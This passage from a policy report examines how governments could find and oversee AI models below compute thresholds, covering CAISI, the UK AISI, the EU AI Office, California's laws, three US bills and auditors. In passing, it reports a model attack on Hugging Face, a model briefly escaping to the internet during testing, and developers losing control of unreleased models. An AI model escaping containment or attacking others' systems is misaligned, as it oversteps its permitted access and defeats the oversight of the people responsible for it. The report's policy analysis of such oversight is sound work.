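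A law could protect anyone who tells a designated government office, in confidence, about a dangerous capability in any model. Reporting to an office rather than the press would address most of a company's concerns about trade secrets. Some reports would be mistaken or malicious, so officials would need other evidence, such as cloud records, before acting on one.

### Reports from victims and the public

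Victims may notice an attack by a model before its developer does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But they usually see only the effects. Their server logs may contain signs of an AI agent but seldom enough to identify the model, so police or a security agency would have to trace the accounts and servers the attacker used.

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports from the public and from developers. However, the law's definition of an incident covers only frontier models, so a report about B's version of A's model would not qualify. A victim also has no way of knowing how much compute went into the model used in the attack. A public reporting channel would work better if it accepted any serious incident in which someone suspected AI, and left investigators to determine which model was involved. It would receive many mistaken reports and need staff to sort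 them.

These reports always come after harm has occurred. They are much more likely for hacking and fraud than for biology, because the victim of an unusual infection would have no reason to suspect that a model was involved.

### Government purchasing and intelligence

Governments buy a lot of software, and they could require suppliers to name every AI model in a product and the base model it was built on, and to report any change. This would need no new powers over developers, and a supplier that objected could decline the contract. The disclosures would reveal models offered only as a service, which trackers find hard to identify. But a supplier may not know how the base model was trained, and companies that don't sell to the government would be unaffected. A short standard form would keep the cost down for small suppliers.

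Intelligence agencies can look for models whose owners want to hide them, such as those of a foreign military laboratory, by intercepting communications, recruiting insiders and photographing data centres from space. Some of this work no longer requires a spy agency, since Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres with satellite images and building permits. But A's 1,900 chips would draw about three megawatts, and an ordinary commercial data centre could house them without any visible change. Satellite images are therefore much more useful for estimating a country's total computing capacity than for finding a single below-threshold model.

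Intelligence agencies also face legal limits on spying at home, and they often cannot share what they know without exposing how they learned it. A tip is therefore most useful when it leads officials to a source they can use openly, such as a cloud company's records obtained by court order.

### One model and three companies

The chances of noticing A's model depend heavily on whether A publishes the weights or licenses them privately to B.

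| Stage | If A publishes the weights | If A licenses them only to B |
|---|---|---|
| A trains the model | The cloud company sees 1,900 busy chips but has no duty to report them | The same |
| A finishes it | Trackers could find it within days | Only an insider or A's own records would reveal it |
| B fine-tunes it | Trackers find B's version only if B uploads it | Only an insider or B's own records would reveal it |
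| C runs it | A government customer could ask which model it uses; a victim might report an attack | The same, but nobody could look up A's model |

B's work is the hardest to detect. It uses one percent of A's compute, or 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which 64 H100s could complete in about 27 days. No cloud company would find that unusual, and no realistic reporting rule for cloud companies would cover it. Yet the model becomes good at finding software flaws during B's fine-tuning. If B does not upload its version, a government will probably learn of it only from an insider, from C's customers or after an attack.

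Knowing about A's model would still help, because officials who had found it on a sharing site could fine-tune a copy for hacking and learn roughly what a company like B could achieve. If A had licensed the model privately, officials would have to trace the connection backwards, by asking C who its supplier was and B which base model it used. Both companies could refuse to answer unless a law or contract required them to.

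## Which institutions could do the monitoring, and with what powers?

A government that wants to find and test below-threshold models needs a body to look for them, and that body will sometimes have to demand information that a company would rather not share. As of December 2026, most of the bodies that follow AI for governments see only what developers choose to show them or what anyone can download. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents from developers whose models fall well below its main compute threshold and can test those models.

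### The 2021 proposal to monitor AI continuously

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments track AI much as they track inflation and road traffic. Jess Whittlestone was then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They thought officials relied too much on calling in experts when a problem arose, which was slow and left no lasting record.

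Whittlestone and Clark proposed both measurement and monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a question, such as whether face-recognition programs work equally well for everyone. Monitoring means repeating the measurement so that officials notice changes. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face-recognition programs and found significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted tests like this to run continuously, because companies keep updating their products.

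They also wanted governments to follow AI research through published papers, benchmark results and the compute, data and money that went into it. For language models, they expected large uses of compute to give early warning of who was about to build something powerful. This warning would miss the same efficient models that compute thresholds miss, because both use compute to predict capability.

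The proposal was mostly about bias, jobs and national competitiveness. Dangerous capabilities were a small part of it, although Whittlestone and Clark suggested tracking public research on systems that could attack or defend software on their own. They listed eight kinds of pilot project, and most of them now exist in some form.

| Pilot project | Nearest equivalent since then |
|---|---|
| Find out whom AI datasets leave out | Mostly academic studies |
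| Compare countries' AI research | Stanford's AI Index and the OECD's policy observatory, both older than the proposal |
| Hold competitions that measure progress | The US military's AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025 |
| Fund better ways of assessing AI | Test-building by the US and UK institutes |
| Track AI's use for particular economic tasks | Anthropic's own index of how people use Claude |
| Record harm caused by AI | The private AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor |
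| Track adoption by sector | The US Census Bureau's business survey |
| Track who controls talent, compute and data | Epoch AI's databases |

Private organisations run several of these, including the ones most useful for finding below-threshold models. Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement that served their own commercial interests. That does not fairly describe Epoch AI, but a government that depends on its database cannot decide which models the database covers.

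Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that officials without good information would be surprised by new AI products and respond with hurried, ill-informed laws. The panic over Mythos in spring 2026 looks similar, but the US government already had a testing body with an agreement to test Anthropic's models. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw this problem too, and thought the most natural way for their proposal to fail was for a government to create a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers. They therefore recommended starting with small projects that a particular department had asked for.

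Under their proposal, officials would examine only what any customer could buy, and would not ask to see companies' intellectual property. That is enough for an open-weight model, but not for one that a company uses only internally. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, asks for much more. At a minimum, it recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of AI hardware, along with protection for whistleblowers. Otherwise, it warns, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

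### The bodies that exist now

Five public bodies in the United States, Britain and the EU already do some of this work.

| Body | Main job | How it gets access | Reach below the thresholds | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests models, mainly for security risks | Voluntary agreements or downloads | Any open-weight model it chooses | Selected evaluations |
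| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models and researches safeguards | Voluntary agreements or downloads | Any open-weight model it chooses | Frequent research and test results |
| EU AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Legal demands, backed by fines | General-purpose models from about 10^23 FLOP | Guidance, and a list of systemic-risk models that the Act requires |
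| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports | Reports from developers and the public | None | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
| California Department of Technology | Recommends changes to the law's definitions | None | None, though it can recommend a new threshold | A yearly report |

**CAISI** is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta was not among the five, although the blog post *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (stephenvantran, 2026) concluded that CAISI had signed up every major American developer of frontier models. CAISI relies on companies' consent, so "regulator" is too strong a word for it. A company can withdraw from an agreement or show the testers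 less than they ask for.

CAISI is also small and easy for a president to reshape. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2024. The Trump administration renamed and refocused it in 2025 without a new law. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act that would have established the centre by statute. Its director would still have been a political appointee chosen by the Commerce Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

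**AISI** has no more legal power than CAISI, but it has much more money. In 2025, it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It is part of a government ministry, and ministers changed its name and priorities in 2025, so it is not independent of the government either. Its influence comes mostly from the quality of its tests, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. A small company that has never heard from AISI has no such reason, but AISI can still test that company's model if the weights are public.

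**The EU AI Office** has real powers but also many duties besides monitoring. It is a department of the European Commission and had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on model safety. A panel of up to 60 scientists advises it. They must be independent of AI developers, which makes them the part of the system best protected from companies and politicians.

**California's two departments** do not test models. The Office of Emergency Services can read a report but has no power under SB 53 to examine the model it describes. SB 53 also places duties only on developers, so the state cannot use it to ask a cloud company who rented 1,900 chips. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

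### How a qualified alert leads to a designation

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the EU's scientific panel to the AI Office. The panel can send one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. A model does not need to have passed 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, the process can go as follows:

1. The panel gathers evidence. If it needs information that only the developer has, it can ask the Commission to demand it.
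2. The panel sends the alert, which must describe the facts, give reasons and name a contact at the company.
3. The Commission informs a board of representatives from the EU's member states. It can then require the developer to hand over documents.
4. If the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying with the Act, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an interface or to the source code.
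5. The Commission decides whether to place the model in the systemic-risk class, using the criteria in Annex XIII.
6. If it does, the developer takes on the full set of duties. The Commission can order it to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

The panel can only start this process. The Act allows the Commission to act on an alert but does not require it to, and it sets no deadline for deciding on a designation.

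Another limit is that these powers may not cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's model. In the previous section's hypothetical example, Company A trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Company B fine-tuned it to find software flaws using 1 percent as much compute. The panel could raise an alert about A's model, and the Commission could demand A's records. But the powers in steps 3 to 6 apply to providers, and B probably does not count as the provider of a general-purpose model because it used far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could therefore investigate the harmless version more easily than the dangerous one. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could try to treat B as a provider, but B would have a good argument in court.

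### Three bills in Congress

In the United States, members of Congress have made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, but the June draft that would have written CAISI into law would also have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

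**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that the July version sorted developers into tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and its original Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

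The July version defined incidents better than California does. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of its four categories of incident, including loss of control of a model, required no harm. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, if the models counted as frontier models. The bill would also have created a public register of large frontier developers and their owners. Officials already know most of those companies, so the register would have done little to help them find a small developer.

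**The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the approval requirement as a full licensing system that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Private verifiers would do the testing under this bill too.

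The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, and models would have to meet government standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that the bill's emergency power would be for serious and immediate dangers.

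Testing before internal use would cover models like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Evaluators who work inside a company would also be well placed to notice a small model distilled from a large one, if their instructions let them examine it. This approach would not cover companies that have no evaluators.

That is the main weakness of all three bills for monitoring below-threshold models. Their sponsors present them as rules for frontier AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, praising it for focusing "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Companies A and B would probably fall outside all three bills.

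### Company auditors and private verifiers

In September 2026, several AI companies joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Trump's AI task force plans to issue minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January.

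These auditors will be in place long before the ones Illinois requires from 2028. But companies will start hiring them a month before the standards exist, and each company will choose and pay its own. The contract will determine whether an auditor sees a company's smaller models. The accord applies only to companies that have signed it.

California's SB 813 lets the state credential private verifiers, with the criteria due by 1 May 2027, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Developers do not have to use a verifier. If a developer does and is later sued over harm caused by its AI, a court can consider the audit but does not have to accept it as proof that the developer was careful. The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state from 2029.

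A voluntary system can include small developers. A start-up that sells to hospitals might well pay for a check that would help it in court and reassure its customers. A developer with something to hide would not pay for one, so the system will produce the least information about the models that most worry officials.

### An international body

National bodies have trouble monitoring foreign developers, so some people want an international one. They usually compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check stocks of nuclear material in countries that have agreed to let them in. AI models are harder to track than enriched uranium, which is hard to make and easy to weigh, because anyone with access to a finished model can copy it in minutes. An AI agency could probably inspect large data centres in a similar way, but a training run below the reporting threshold can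 fit in an ordinary one.

Existing international arrangements are much weaker. The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 to assess existing research, but the panel cannot inspect anything. Several countries' AI institutes have formed a network to develop shared testing methods. A more modest body could build on that network by dividing the thousands of public models among the institutes, which would share their test results. This would not need a treaty. CAISI and AISI have already worked this way on one model, Kimi K3, which they tested together.

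### What each design would reach

| Design | Who tests | Can anyone stop a release? | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Frontier developers' models, including internal ones |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Yes, release needs approval | The most advanced models |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | The government, if a model is dangerous | Frontier developers' models, with more duties for larger firms |
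| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | No | Whatever the six companies show their auditors |
| California's SB 813 | State-approved private verifiers | No | Those of any developer that volunteers |
| A network of national institutes | Government testers | No | Open-weight models of any size |

The designs with the strongest powers cover the largest developers, while those that could cover small developers cannot compel anyone. Only the EU has legal powers over models below its compute threshold.

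### Practical choices in California

The Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law describes an approach it calls "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and then checks what they say about the results. The report identifies three choices California has to make early, because they will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

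The first is which companies to cover, which also determines where the state builds expertise. If the Office of Emergency Services only reads reports from the few companies training models above 10^26 FLOP, its staff will learn a lot about those companies and very little about any others.

California must also decide how detailed a company's published safety framework has to be. An auditor can't check a promise to "test models appropriately", because almost any test would satisfy it. The promise would be checkable if it named the hacking tests the company will run, stated a budget per task, and committed the company to delaying release if the model passes more than a specified share of the tests.

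The third choice is how to sort incident reports by urgency. A hospital under attack needs help within the hour, while a report that a model briefly reached the internet during testing can wait a day, even though it may be more important. OpenAI's staff saw a similar escape in late May and did not recognise what it meant. These reports need readers who understand AI agents, so an office that mostly deals with fires and earthquakes has to recruit them. It has begun to do so, and one of the Carnegie report's writers now works there.

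The Carnegie report supports this approach partly because of what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but waiting leaves the public exposed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for such a fast-changing technology. The Carnegie report does not consider SB 53 sufficient, though, and calls for the state to improve its capacity for evaluation and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

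### Capture by the largest companies

A monitoring body needs people who understand AI, and most of them work for the companies it would monitor. Two contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which does not make the report wrong. But a tester who hopes to work at a company next year has a reason to be lenient with it.

Companies also help to write the rules. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

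As a partial safeguard, the July version of FRONTIER required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether AI auditors were still independent of the industry. Changing who pays the auditors would help more. A regulator could collect a fee from all large developers, hire the auditors itself and assign them to companies, so that no auditor would lose a client by reporting bad news.

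Below the thresholds, the more likely problem is that a monitoring body will look for faults in models that powerful people dislike. Large companies would benefit if officials spent their time on small competitors, and governments like to show that foreign models are worse. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek may have been fair, but the Commerce Secretary used them to advertise American AI. A monitoring body should publish its rule for choosing models, such as testing every open-weight model above a certain benchmark score, and apply it to both domestic and foreign models.

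### Trade secrets and hazardous findings

Companies worry that officials will leak their methods, and a government that collected the weights of many unreleased models would be an attractive target for thieves. Testing on the developer's premises avoids this, which is one of the better arguments for the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators. These concerns hardly apply to open-weight models, because their developers have already published the weights, which are the most valuable part.

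Publishing the findings can also be dangerous. If a testing body announced that a particular free model could help someone make a toxin, and explained how it got the model to help, it would also be informing people who want to make one. If it said nothing, hospitals and DNA suppliers could not prepare. A reasonable compromise is to publish the model's name, the kind of danger and its severity, and to give the method only to people who can use it for defence. In the worst biological cases, the testing body may need to withhold even the name, at least until defences are ready.

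California keeps incident reports confidential, so outside researchers cannot check whether the state responded sensibly. The yearly anonymised summary will help a little, but if only two or three companies file reports, it may have to be vague to protect their identities.

### Reliance on voluntary access

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory, independent audits and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. That same month, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but argued that only legislation would make every company accept them.

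Voluntary access has worked fairly well so far with the largest companies, which have reputations to protect and want to influence future laws. It also let AISI and CAISI begin testing years before any American law could have required it. But a company can stop cooperating when a test result threatens a profitable release. Companies like B, with no public profile and no relationship with the government, have little reason to agree to testing at all.

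Requiring a test by law does not guarantee a good one either. OpenAI's June 2026 federal proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before a release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to test models well and on time.

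A rough sum shows how quickly small models could use up that staff. Suppose a body has 50 testers working in pairs, and a careful test takes a pair two weeks. In a 48-week working year, it can test

25 × 24 = 600 models.

In the earlier example of testing in stages, a quick screen of 10,000 models flagged about 509 for a careful test. Those alone would occupy all 50 testers for about ten months. A body with a deadline for every frontier release would naturally put off testing below-threshold models, so a government that wants them tested should give that work its own staff and budget.

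### Slow action after a warning

Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models catch up in hacking as quickly as AISI estimates, a hacking capability that first appeared in a frontier model on the day the bill passed could be freely available for about a year before the government's evaluators started work. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill passed, but would have to know when to use that power.

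California is not much faster. Moses notes that its laws usually take effect the January after they pass, unless legislators pass them as urgent measures, which takes a two-thirds vote. A bill passed in 2027 without that vote would take effect in January 2028.

Definitions can cause further delay. In 2022, Congress passed a law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that four years later, officials still had not settled which incidents count. An AI law could avoid some of this delay by listing a few events that always count, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, and leaving harder cases for later.

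High legal thresholds for action also cause delay. The July version of FRONTIER set about the same bar for a catastrophic risk as California's law. It counted help with a weapon only if that help was "not otherwise publicly available". As dangerous abilities spread to free models, a company could use this wording to argue that its later model adds no catastrophic risk, because people can already get the same help from a model they downloaded last year.

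### What should a monitoring body do once it finds something?

A monitoring body needs different powers at different stages, and it should need stronger evidence to use the more burdensome ones. Answering a question takes a company little effort, so a credible tip should be enough to justify asking. Stopping a product could ruin a small company, so officials should first have to confirm the danger with a second test.

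At the start, the most useful power is to preserve and obtain evidence. The monitoring body should be able to order a developer to keep the model's weights and logs, name the base model and answer questions within a few days. It should also be able to ask the same of cloud companies and businesses that use the model. The duty to comply should apply however much compute was used to train the model, because the body often won't know that figure when it asks.

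The second power is to **warn people**. It is the only power that works even if the developer is abroad, anonymous or out of business. If a model can find a new kind of software flaw, the monitoring body should tell the software's makers and give them time to fix it. This could conflict with the aims of other parts of the same government. For example, an intelligence agency with exclusive early access to a model under President Trump's June order might prefer to use a flaw rather than report it. The monitoring body should therefore have a legal duty to warn defenders, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the intelligence agencies must approve.

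How officials can restrict a model depends on how people get access to it. If a company runs the model on its own servers, officials could order it to limit who may use the model or to switch it off. If the company uses the model only internally, they could order it to stop a dangerous experiment. The Governor of California has proposed an emergency shutdown power that would suit both cases. The most officials can do about an open-weight model is slow its spread by asking sharing sites to remove the files, so they would do better to spend their effort on defences. Any restriction should expire after a few weeks unless the government renews it and publishes its reasons, and the developer should be able to appeal quickly.

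Suppose an employee of Company B reports that B's version of Company A's model can write working attacks on hospital software. If A's weights are public, CAISI or AISI could fine-tune a copy, confirm that the danger is plausible and warn the hospitals' suppliers, but neither could require B to respond to inquiries. The EU's AI Office could question A but might have no power over B. California's Office of Emergency Services could accept the report, but SB 53 would give it no power to act on the model.
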